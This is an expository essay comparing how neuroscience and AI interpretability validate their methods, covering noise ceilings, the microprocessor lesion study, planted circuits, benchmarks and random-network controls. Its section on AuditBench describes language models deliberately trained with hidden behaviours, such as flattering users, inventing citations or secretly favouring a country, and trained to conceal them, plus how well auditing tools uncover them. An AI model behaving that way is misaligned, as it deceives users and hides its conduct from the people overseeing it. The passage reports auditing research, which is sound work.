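Suppose a researcher shows a mouse a set of video clips, each several times, and averages a neuron's responses to each clip. The averaged response is

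$$r = s + \varepsilon$$

where $s$ depends on the clip and $\varepsilon$ is the noise that averaging has not removed. The *reliability* $\rho$ of the averages is the share of their variance, across clips, that comes from $s$:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

The researcher cannot observe $s$ directly, but can run the experiment twice and correlate the two sets of averages. The two sets share $s$ and have independent noise, so their expected correlation is $\rho$.

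A model that sees only the clips can predict $s$ but not $\varepsilon$. If $m$ is its prediction, the noise contributes nothing to the covariance of $m$ and $r$, and therefore

$$\text{corr}(m, r) = \frac{\text{cov}(m, s)}{\sigma_m\,\sigma_r} = \text{corr}(m, s)\,\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_r} = \text{corr}(m, s)\,\sqrt{\rho}$$

For a perfect model, $\text{corr}(m, s) = 1$, so the highest possible score is $\sqrt{\rho}$, called the *noise ceiling*. If the reliability is 0.36, the ceiling is 0.6. A model that scores 0.45 has reached 0.45/0.6 = 75% of the ceiling, but it explains only 0.75², or 56%, of the variance that a perfect model could explain. Readers therefore need to know which of the two percentages a paper reports.

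The table shows what the same model would score with fewer or more repeats of each clip, assuming that the reliability of 0.36 came from ten repeats.

| Repeats | Reliability | Noise ceiling | Score of the model | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 75% |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 75% |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 75% |

The same model scores far higher with 100 repeats than with one, so raw scores from different experiments are not comparable.

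Repeats also take time away from new material. In each session, Bae and colleagues showed six clips, totaling one minute, ten times each. They used the repeats to check whether the neurons were responding reliably and spent most of the session on other videos. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a digital twin, an artificial network trained on this mouse's responses. Training such a network requires varied videos.

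The ceiling also depends on what the researcher counts as noise. In most of the regions that Meshulam and colleagues studied, more than half of the neurons had activity that correlated with movements of the nose, paws, pupils or tongue. If a mouse moves differently each time it sees a clip, some of the variation in neural activity between repeats comes from the movement. A model that receives the movements as well as the clips could then score above a ceiling calculated by treating that variation as noise.

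### Why many models fit the same data

A model can score close to the ceiling for the wrong reason. Mariya Toneva describes a case from her research in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026). Language models trained only on text could predict activity in parts of the brain that process the sounds of speech. The models represented the number of letters in a word, and longer written words tend to have more sounds. When her group disrupted a model's representation of word length, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex.

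Recording people as they listen to more stories would be an inefficient way to discover this, because in nearly all stories, words with more letters also tend to have more sounds. It would be better to choose words that don't follow this pattern, such as "through", which has seven letters and three sounds, and "taxi", which has four letters and five sounds. If two models make almost the same predictions, more of the same data helps only slowly, because halving the uncertainty in a score takes about four times as much data. It doesn't help at all if their predictions are identical for every stimulus in the experiment. Toneva says the group noticed the problem only because the auditory cortex is already fairly well understood.

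Simple tasks create the same difficulty. In the wheel task, the pattern can have four levels of contrast on either side, or be absent, so the mouse sees only nine different displays. A neuron's average response to them at each moment is therefore nine numbers, which very different models could reproduce. Some variables in the task also occur together. A correct choice earns water, which the mouse licks up, so Meshulam and colleagues could not distinguish activity related to reward from activity related to licking. Another thousand sessions of the same task would not resolve this, but a task in which rewards sometimes arrive without licking could help.

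Partial recording adds a further ambiguity. Suppose that two recorded neurons, A and B, each have a variance of 1, and that their activity has a correlation of 0.5. At least two circuits could produce this:

- A drives B, so that $B = 0.5A + \text{noise}$, where the noise has a variance of 0.75.
- An unrecorded neuron C, also with a variance of 1, drives both. $A = \sqrt{0.5}\,C + \text{noise}$ and $B = \sqrt{0.5}\,C + \text{noise}$, where the two noises are independent and have a variance of 0.5.

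If the activity follows a normal distribution, the two circuits give the same joint distribution of A and B, so no amount of recording from A and B can tell them apart. Knowing that A fires first may not help, since C's signal could take longer to reach B. Silencing A would distinguish the circuits, because B would change only in the first. Recording C would also help, because the correlation between A and B disappears in the second circuit once a researcher controls for C.

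One way to deal with partial recording is to combine recordings from different animals. *Inpainting the Neural Picture* uses 20 sessions from the brain-wide map, each with 3 to 7 areas recorded at the same time, to infer the activity of areas that a given session missed. It tests the method by hiding a recorded area and trying to predict its activity. The method might fill in a missing area's activity where the recorded areas reflect it, but it can't recover the rest.

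### What interpretability researchers lack

Interpretability researchers have plenty of recordings but too few inputs, labels and models that would allow a clear test.

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues faced several of these shortages in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), a study of a language model that operates live websites. At each step, the model received a list of the actions available on the page and was supposed to choose one. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list, such as typing into a search box that didn't exist.

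**Matched inputs.** According to Aghzal and colleagues, most successful explanations in interpretability come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. In such tasks, researchers can easily write two sentences that differ only in whether they contain "key" or "keys", then patch activations from one into the other. Two steps on live websites differ in the page, the task and everything the model has done so far. Aghzal and colleagues tried to construct pairs by taking steps where the model had chosen a valid action and deleting that action from the list. The model then invented an action in only 38% of cases, and after a single step the two runs had diverged too much to compare.

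The researchers had more success with a probe. Given one invented and one valid action, it picked out the invented one about 80% of the time, using activations saved before the model began to write. Steering along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. But steering lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions, so the direction was partly tied to one format. The researchers also adjusted chosen attention heads and layers of units, and the best of these interventions corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions.

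**Concept labels.** The labels in Aghzal and colleagues' study of invented actions are unusually reliable because anyone can check whether an action is on a list. Deception has no such list, so someone has to decide which replies count as lies. Dictionaries of features need no labels, but they still depend on their training data. Aghzal and colleagues found no interpretable features behind the invented actions in existing sparse autoencoders. They argue that such features reflect whatever is common in the training text, which may contain few examples of behavior such as keeping track of a goal over many steps. That is plausible, though a dictionary could also fail here for the same reasons it fails on ordinary text.

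To find out whether a method works, researchers need networks whose mechanisms they already know. They have proposed detailed circuits for only a few behaviours of language models, which helps explain why Sun and Toneva tested their methods on the sentences about Mary and John, as did Sutter and colleagues. The circuit proposed for those sentences is itself a research finding and could be wrong in places. Some researchers therefore build small networks that contain a mechanism they chose in advance.

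Most developers do not publish checkpoints, which are copies of a network's weights saved during training. Sutter and colleagues could test their maps on partly trained models only because the developers of Pythia had published its checkpoints.

Even leading models have invented page elements when restricted to a few basic actions. Aghzal and colleagues, however, examined the internals of a small model with public weights, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The leading models' weights are private, so outsiders cannot check whether those models make the same mistake for the same reason as the small one.

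Most of these shortages would be easier to fix than similar shortages in neuroscience. A laboratory can write new prompts in a week, and companies already have the checkpoints and weights that outsiders lack. Reliable labels are harder to produce because they depend on a definition that researchers have not yet agreed on.

### More data or better theory?

Rotstein and Santamaria (2022) think neuroscience needs theory more urgently than data. The subtitle of their paper, *Development of theoretical frameworks in neuroscience*, refers to "a sea of data". They complain that theorists haven't agreed on how to build a theory, or on whether an overarching one is desirable. Most models address one problem or one dataset, so a result from one species or scale is hard to apply to another.

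More data cannot always make up for a lack of theory. For example, a linear system can be described by its response to a brief stimulus, because its response to a long stimulus is the sum of its responses to the brief ones that make it up. But neurons are not linear. A neuron that tires after the first pulse will respond less to a long stimulus than the sum predicts, and recording its response to single pulses a thousand more times would never reveal this. Artificial networks are also evidence that theory is needed, because researchers have complete access to them but still do not completely understand them.

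Kyllmann and Keesey make the best case for data. They argue that nobody could make meaningful progress in understanding a microprocessor without its wiring diagram, yet neuroscientists have long tried to do the equivalent with brains. They call connectomes, the wiring diagrams of nervous systems, necessary but not sufficient, and some predictions based on connectomes have held up. In the fly, for example, researchers had described two subtypes of a visual neuron called Dm3. The wiring revealed a third, and showed that the fibres of each subtype line up with a different axis of the eye's hexagonal grid. These findings led to the prediction of a circuit for seeing shapes and edges, which recordings from live flies later supported.

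In another case, the wiring showed two subtypes of neuron that each inhibit the pathway feeding the other. This suggested that the neurons form a switch between two streams of information about fly-sized objects, and that aggression would affect the switch. Experiments confirmed that aggressive behaviour depends on the switch. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* describes a whole-brain simulation in which each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the total, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The simulation predicts changes in firing from the connectome, without any training.

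These successes are impressive, but reviewers naturally collect predictions that worked, and Kyllmann and Keesey do not count the ones that failed. The simulation also needed a simple theory of what a neuron does with its inputs.

Some gaps can be filled only by measurement. A theory might suggest that worm neurons communicate outside synapses, but only an experiment can determine which ones do and how strongly. Other gaps remain because researchers lack a rival hypothesis. Without one, they don't know which stimulus to add to separate reward from licking, or letters from sounds. In artificial networks, the problem is mostly a lack of hypotheses, at least for people who have the weights. Both problems are serious in mammalian brains, where researchers record so few of the neurons at once.

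Theory also affects how many animals to study. Rotstein and Santamaria argue from evolution that animals of one species should solve the same problem in several different ways. Meshulam and colleagues noticed a similar difference among their mice, some of which turned the wheel with one paw and others with both. If the mice also differ in how they decide, a map pooled from 139 brains may describe a procedure that no single mouse uses. A researcher who expects such differences would try to record from many more areas in each mouse before adding more mice.

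## Do the methods find a mechanism that is already known?

Kyllmann and Keesey argue that nobody could make sense of a microprocessor without its wiring diagram. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, had the complete diagram and could record or disable any part of the chip. They tested whether standard neuroscience methods would then reveal how it works. They could check the answer, which nobody can do for a brain, because engineers understand a microprocessor from its overall organisation down to its individual switches.

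The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical version ran the Atari game console. An earlier team had photographed the silicon through a microscope and reconstructed the connections among 3,510 transistors, which are electrically controlled switches. The reconstruction was accurate enough for a simulated chip to run video games. Jonas and Kording treated three of the games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were an animal's behaviours.

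They also described what a good explanation of the chip would contain. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that control its other parts. One instruction might make the arithmetic unit add the contents of two *registers*, each of which stores a small number. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. A method succeeds to the extent that it leads a researcher towards this account.

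### What the methods found in the chip

Jonas and Kording analyzed the chip's wiring with an algorithm that sorts cells into types by their connections. Around three of the registers, it picked out transistors that hold a value from one step to the next, others that mostly invert a signal, and others that control traffic between the registers and a shared line. These groups are real features of the circuit, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor. But nobody could tell from the groups that the chip executes instructions.

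To lesion a transistor, they forced it to stay on and checked whether each game still got far enough to draw its first frame. They did this for every transistor:

| Games that no longer started | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

The counts add up to 3,511, so at least one of them is slightly off. Transistors carry out simple operations that any program may use, but by the usual logic of lesion studies, 186 of them are specific to a single game, and a researcher might conclude that one is a "Donkey Kong transistor". Suppose Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that adds two large numbers while starting up. A transistor that handles the last carry would then seem specific to Donkey Kong, although a fourth game might need it too. The 1,565 transistors without any apparent function are no easier to interpret, since some may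 matter only after the first frame.

Jonas and Kording next tested whether transistors were tuned to pixel brightness. They counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned, some to one preferred brightness. But none of the five shown in the paper has a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. Their tuning probably reflected differences between stages of the game.

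Pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, but the number that switched at the same moment did not match what independent switching would produce. Recordings of neurons show the same combination. When Jonas and Kording averaged the switching over regions of the chip, as an electrode averages over nearby cells, they found different rhythms in different regions. These rhythms are by-products of the chip's computation, whereas neuroscientists often treat such rhythms in the brain as clues to how its areas communicate.

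They also tested for *Granger causality*. One signal Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the other signal beyond what that signal's own past allows. The method correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. In Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it wrongly found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

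Finally, Jonas and Kording used dimensionality reduction to describe the activity of all the transistors as a mixture of six patterns. Two patterns followed the two phases of the clock that paces the chip, and another followed the signal for reading from or writing to memory. These findings are correct, but they would not lead anyone to the idea of an instruction or an adder. Jonas and Kording also chose six because it gave the most interpretable patterns, which favoured a neat result. They then identified the patterns by comparing them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and nobody has such a list for a brain.

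### Is a chip a fair test?

A small team designed the chip over a few years, using one kind of component that behaves the same way every time. Brains evolved, are noisy and contain hundreds of types of neuron. A typical neuron also has far more inputs than a transistor. Jonas and Kording argue that most of these differences should make the chip easier to analyse. They see little reason to expect any of the methods to give more meaningful results on a brain.

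That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because some of the methods rely on properties that brains have and chips lack. In most animals, losing one neuron changes little because many others carry similar information. In the chip, 44% of the transistors are each necessary for all three games, so silencing one transistor is a poor substitute for silencing a brain region. Jonas and Kording agree that lesioning larger parts, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, but they deny that locating a function amounts to understanding it.

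Another objection is that the games were a poor choice of behaviour to study. A game uses many of the chip's functions at once. The simulator was also too slow to run a game for long, so the recordings cover only the start of each game, with no one playing. Jonas and Kording accept that lesions would be more informative if the chip repeated a single operation. They answer that neuroscientists have the same problem, because even a simple task usually involves attention, several senses and other processes.

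This describes neuroscience fairly, but it attributes the failure to the choice of task rather than the methods of analysis. An experimenter who could run any program on the chip might make it add 1 and 1, then 1 and 2, and look for what changed. Interpretability researchers have this freedom with artificial networks.

The study also has no score for how close each result came to the textbook account. Jonas and Kording judged this themselves and found that every method fell well short, so the study cannot show which method is best.

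### Neuroscience methods on artificial networks

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes trained networks as a better test of the methods than a chip. The networks' units add up weighted inputs much as neurons do, and networks trained to recognise objects can predict activity in the visual cortex of primates. The test is valid even if the network doesn't work like a brain, as long as the network satisfies the method's assumptions. This requirement rules out some methods. For example, most artificial networks have no internal noise, so a researcher can't study how noise is shared between units without first deciding how to add it.

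Nobody knows in advance which algorithm a trained network uses, and Lindsay counts this as an advantage. People who know the answer can steer an analysis towards it without noticing. Test cases designed by people also contain only mechanisms that somebody has already thought of. In place of a known answer, she wants researchers to use the analysis to predict the result of a new experiment, and then to run that experiment. She grades the outcome on four levels:

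1. The analysis gives no interpretable result.
2. It gives some intuition, but nothing precise enough to test.
3. It suggests a specific experiment.
4. The experiment confirms what the analysis suggested.

Her example is a network that classifies handwritten digits despite several kinds of visual noise. A researcher can use demixed principal component analysis to try to split a layer's activity into components that reflect the digit and components that reflect the noise. If the split succeeds, the researcher can remove the noise components and run the rest of the network. The network should then classify digits more accurately, and if it does, the method reaches the top level.

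The example is hypothetical, and the paper only proposes such tests. A prediction can also come true for another reason. Removing almost any large component might help a network that has too much variable activity, so the researcher should also remove randomly chosen components of the same size.

Some results of this kind exist. Lindsay cites the finding by Morcos and colleagues that selective units were no more important than others. She also cites a 2019 study of recurrent networks, in which a popular measure of similarity between representations depended partly on features unrelated to what the networks computed. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* describes a result from Lindsay's team, which found units that responded only to certain objects, traced the flow of information, and concluded that these units had nothing to do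 with the network's overall ability to recognise things.

Lindsay and David Bau later argued together for applying neuroscience methods to artificial networks. Northeastern University's *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* quotes them as saying this would provide "a much-needed test" of the methods. To make such tests credible, Lindsay recommends that researchers choose the methods and networks beforehand and publish every result, so that the literature doesn't include only the successes.

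### Networks with a mechanism chosen in advance

Interpretability researchers can also write the mechanism themselves. *Tracr* (2023) introduces a compiler that translates a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. Consider a program that reports, at each position in a text, what share of the letters so far are x's. Ordinary units can mark each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head can then average the marks up to each position:

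| Letter | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Anyone who tries an interpretability method on this network knows which units and which head it ought to find.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover programs from the weights of the transformers they had been compiled into. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals. Two programs can compute the same function by different steps, so equivalence alone does not show that the model recovered the right mechanism.

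Thurnherr and Riesen attribute their success to the simple form of compiled weights. The compiler gives each variable its own place in the activations, so there is no superposition. Ordinary training rarely separates variables this cleanly, and according to *Tracr*, researchers will probably never compile a full language model.

Gupta and colleagues made more realistic cases for *InterpBench* (2024). They trained networks to match compiled ones, using interchange interventions so that corresponding parts perform the same steps. They also trained the parts outside the circuit to have no effect on the output. The weights come from training, but the researchers still know the circuit. The collection has 85 such transformers, and one more with a simplified version of the circuit proposed for GPT-2's "Mary" sentences.

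### Scoring methods on a common benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) combines one planted circuit with four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. The tasks are the "Mary" sentences, two-digit arithmetic, questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions.

One track of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. Each input has a changed version, with different names or numbers, and everything outside the circuit takes the activations that it would have on the changed input. Let $m$ be how strongly the network then prefers the right answer to the answer for the changed input. The *faithfulness* of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

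$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is an empty circuit. If $m$ is 4 for the whole network, −4 for the empty circuit and 2 for the circuit under test, then $f$ = 6/8 = 0.75. A circuit with an $m$ of 6 would have an $f$ of 1.25, because it prefers the right answer even more strongly than the network does.

Whether that is good depends on the purpose, so Mueller and colleagues use two scores. The *performance ratio* is the average of $f$ over circuits of different sizes, and is higher for methods that find the parts that help with the task. The *distance* is the average of $|1 - f|$, and is lower for circuits that behave more like the network, with 0 being the best score.

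Circuit sizes range from almost none of the connections to all of them. If a method recovers nothing until its circuits include half of the connections, and then improves steadily, its distance is 0.75, which is what random circuits score on GPT-2. But if a method recovers nothing with 1% of the connections and everything from 2% upwards, its distance is only about 0.01. The score therefore barely reflects failures at the smallest sizes, where people would have the best chance of understanding the circuit.

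The exact way to measure the importance of a connection is to patch it and record the change in $m$, which takes a separate run for every connection. *Attribution patching* estimates all of the effects at once. If a connection carries $a$ on the original input and $a'$ on the changed one, then

$$\text{effect} \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

The gradient estimate assumes that $m$ changes linearly between $a$ and $a'$. Suppose $m = \max(0, a - 1)$, $a = 0$ and $a' = 3$. The true effect is 2, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimate is also zero. Averaging the gradient over five evenly spaced points ending at $a'$ gives 0.8, and multiplying by the change of 3 gives an estimate of 2.4. A version that takes five steps from one input to the other had the best scores overall.

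The benchmark's other track tests how well methods find where a network stores a particular variable. The score is the percentage of interchange interventions that have the predicted effect. For addition, the proposed variable is the carry. The carry in 30 + 47 is zero, so copying it into 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32.

The best method trains a linear alignment map for the variable. On the easier science questions, it located the position of the right answer in Gemma-2 with an average score of 76% across layers. Selecting among plain coordinates of the activations scored 63%, and selecting among sparse autoencoder features scored 54%. Scores for the carry in addition were much lower. Even in the best layer, no method exceeded 65% in Llama-3.1 or 44% in Gemma-2. Because nobody built the addition algorithm into these models, researchers can't tell whether the methods missed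 the carry or the models add without one.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the benchmark. Three teams entered methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the estimates of four methods, which gave the highest performance ratio for the "Mary" sentences in GPT-2, 2.43 against 2.30 for exact patching. Another team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign when it resampled the data. Its distances on the "Mary" sentences were between 0.01 and 0.04 in all four models, but its distance on the colour questions in Llama-3.1 was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for a one-step gradient estimate. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner.

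Only one team entered the track for variables. It added nonlinear functions to the training of the alignment map, which raised the average score for a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%. For the carry, a simpler variant of the team's method scored 53%, while the linear map scored 54%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible map may itself compute the variable, as Sutter and colleagues showed, and call for more controls.

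### Looking for hidden behaviours

Researchers can also plant a behaviour in a model to test whether an investigator notices that something is wrong. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or secretly favouring a country. They also trained the models not to disclose the behaviour when asked.

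The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

| Investigator's tools | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
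| Many raw texts for the target to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose opening words the helper model supplies | 51.6% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

Samuel Marks and colleagues had used two of these techniques, raw text and the user's next message, in a 2025 audit. A model that conceals something in its own replies may reveal it when it writes in another role. The techniques helped only when the helper model wrote a large and varied set of prompts. An investigator that had to write its own prompts did no better than with chat alone.

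Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could bring up relevant evidence and still not help, because the investigator used it too rarely, couldn't separate the signal from the noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. The result therefore applies to the tools as used by this small investigator, and a better investigator might get more out of the same features. A list of ten common faults would also sometimes include the right one by luck, so the differences between tools are more informative than the percentages.

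These audits are a weaker test than the planted circuits. Sheshadri and colleagues know which behaviour they trained into each model, but not which mechanism produces it. An investigator can succeed by noticing flattery in ordinary conversation, without learning anything about the model's internals.

### From planted mechanisms to learned ones

If success on a planted circuit carries over to ordinary networks, the methods that best find the planted circuit should also do best in ordinary networks. Mueller and colleagues report results for both. They score each method on the planted circuit by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen connection inside the circuit above one outside it.

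| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | Distance, GPT-2 (lower is better) | Distance, Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Gradient estimate, one step | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same, replacing activations with their average | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Gradient estimate, five steps between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Gradient estimate, five steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
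| Similarity of signals, without intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Exact patching did best on GPT-2 but worse than random on the planted circuit. Across all ten methods, the rank correlation between the planted-circuit score and performance on the "Mary" sentences is about zero for GPT-2 and 0.65 for Qwen-2.5. Excluding exact patching raises the GPT-2 correlation to 0.35. Ten methods are too few for a precise estimate, but the planted-circuit score was clearly an unreliable predictor of how the methods ranked on GPT-2.

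There are several possible reasons. Exact patching is slow, so Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples. It also measures each connection separately, although removing two together can have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. The scores also differ, because a method has to find the right connections in the planted circuit, while in GPT-2 it only has to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, which several different circuits may do. The mismatch could therefore mean that the planted circuit is unlike natural ones, or that a low distance is weak evidence of having found the real mechanism. None of the entries in the 2025 competition has a score on the planted circuit, so the newest methods do not help decide between these explanations.

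Results may not even carry over from one way of planting a hidden behaviour to another. Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of their models on documents that described the behaviour and the other half on conversations that demonstrated it. With raw texts from the helper model, the investigator succeeded in 86.6% of audits of the document-trained models, or 82.6% after stricter training to keep the behaviour secret. The texts helped much less with the conversation-trained models, and the benefit largely disappeared after the stricter training.

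Tools that use the model's internals followed a similar pattern. On document-trained models with the milder secrecy training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on conversation-trained models the rate stayed at about 34%. Training on documents may leave unusual traces, since other researchers have used simple interpretability methods to recover some of the training text from such models. An unintended behaviour would come from ordinary training data or from rewards, so an auditor would not know which of these success rates to expect.

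## Why do convincing explanations turn out to be wrong?

Nobody deliberately built the mechanisms inside a brain or an ordinary language model, so researchers have no known answer to check their explanations against. They can still ask whether they would have found the same evidence if the explanation were false. In both neuroscience and machine learning, convincing results have failed this check. Some arose by chance, some from a property that usually occurs alongside the one being studied, and some from side effects of an intervention. Others held only under the conditions of the original experiment.

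### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. A scan divides space into small blocks called *voxels*. For each voxel, the researchers tested whether the signal was stronger while a photograph was shown than during rest. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

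A researcher who runs 1,000 tests at the usual 5% level should expect about 50 false positives even if there is nothing to find. Bennett and colleagues used a much stricter level of 0.1%, but with 8,064 tests they should still have expected about eight. False positives in a scan also tend to clump together, and a clump looks like an active brain region. This happens because the software blurs each image, which makes neighbouring voxels share the same noise.

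The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. To keep the risk of even one false positive at 5% across 1,000 tests, each test has to pass at 0.005%. Such a strict threshold can hide real effects, so many researchers instead limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the findings. Bennett and colleagues tried both kinds of correction, and no voxel in the salmon passed either one, even when they relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%.

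When Bennett and colleagues published the study in a journal, they also reported that 143 of the 490 brain-scanning studies from 2008 that they examined in five journals had not made such a correction. Around that time, the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher told Science News, in *Trawling the brain*, that many published findings in her field were unlikely to replicate.

Using the same data to select a result and measure its size tends to exaggerate the size, even when researchers correct for the number of tests. Suppose a researcher measures how much each of GPT-2's 144 heads affects some behaviour and reports the largest effect. If no head affects the behaviour, random error will still put the largest measurement about 2.6 standard errors above zero on average. If the researcher measures the chosen head again on new prompts, its measured effect will average zero.

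### Interpretable features in random networks

The artificial equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights. It has learned nothing, so a method that finds a learned mechanism in it must be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a search through the activations of a copy of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with random weights. Without a correction for multiple tests, the search found components of the activations that correlated with whether a film review was positive. The correction would remove this result, but it would not help where a method scores far above chance on random networks.

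Sparse autoencoders have had this problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. For each feature, another language model read the texts that activated it most strongly and wrote a description. It then used the description to identify passages in which the words that activate the feature were correctly marked. A high score means that the description predicts when the feature is active.

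In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell almost to chance only when Heap and colleagues gave a word new random numbers each time it occurred. This indicates that the other random networks had preserved information about which word they were given. They turn the word "papers" into roughly the same activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "papers" that is easy to describe accurately. The resulting score comes from the text rather than from anything the network learned.

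Heap and colleagues looked for a measure that would separate the two kinds of network. If $p_i$ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token $i$, the *entropy* of the feature is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, while in random ones it stayed low. High entropy alone does not indicate a learned concept, because a feature that responds to nothing in particular also has it. But some features in the trained networks had both high entropy and accurate descriptions, which makes them better candidates. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average score cannot show that autoencoders find something in trained networks, not that they find nothing.

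Whereas Heap and colleagues randomised the network, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder. They kept either the encoder or the dictionary at its random starting values, or let the dictionary entries move only a limited distance. The autoencoders worked on ordinary trained language models and did almost as well as fully trained ones:

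| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reading concepts from features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The partly random autoencoders could still learn a lot, however. In the version with limited movement, each entry had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. It could still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, whereas two random directions in the main model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. In the other versions, whichever half was not frozen could adapt to the frozen one. The comparison shows that these four measures hardly depend on whether the autoencoder has found the right directions, but not that the fully trained version failed to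 find them.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations for which they knew the right directions. They generated the activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and made some features much more common than others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, nearly all of them common ones. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the rare features.

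### How to use a random network as a control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes to make such comparisons a routine statistical test. A researcher applies the method to the trained network and to $B$ random ones. If $k$ of the random networks score at least as high as the trained one, then

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

With 100 random networks, of which 3 do as well as the trained one, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04.

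The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe. Probes that read from BERT whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better than probes on 100 random copies at any layer. A random network still gives each word its own activations, so a probe can learn that reviews containing "awful" tend to be negative. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random copies grew in later layers and might have become significant with more than the 1,000 sentences used here. For parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers still did better than those on the random copies.

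The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small Pythia model. A probe on the model's *embeddings*, the numbers that represent each token before any layer has processed it, already explained about 45% of the variation. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered this to about 38%, and trained layers did clearly better than random ones. So the trained layers had learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

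In this last test the random copies kept the trained embeddings, because the question was what the layers had added. Other questions need other comparisons, or *null models*:

| Null model | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The same activations with shuffled labels | Could the probe have reached this score by fitting noise? |
| All weights random | Does the result depend on training? |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | Did the layers add anything? |
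| A partly trained copy | Did the result appear when the network learned the task? |

Beating a random network is a weak test, by the paper's own account. The trained network may still contain the property for a reason unrelated to the behaviour under study.

### Letters, sounds and brain scores

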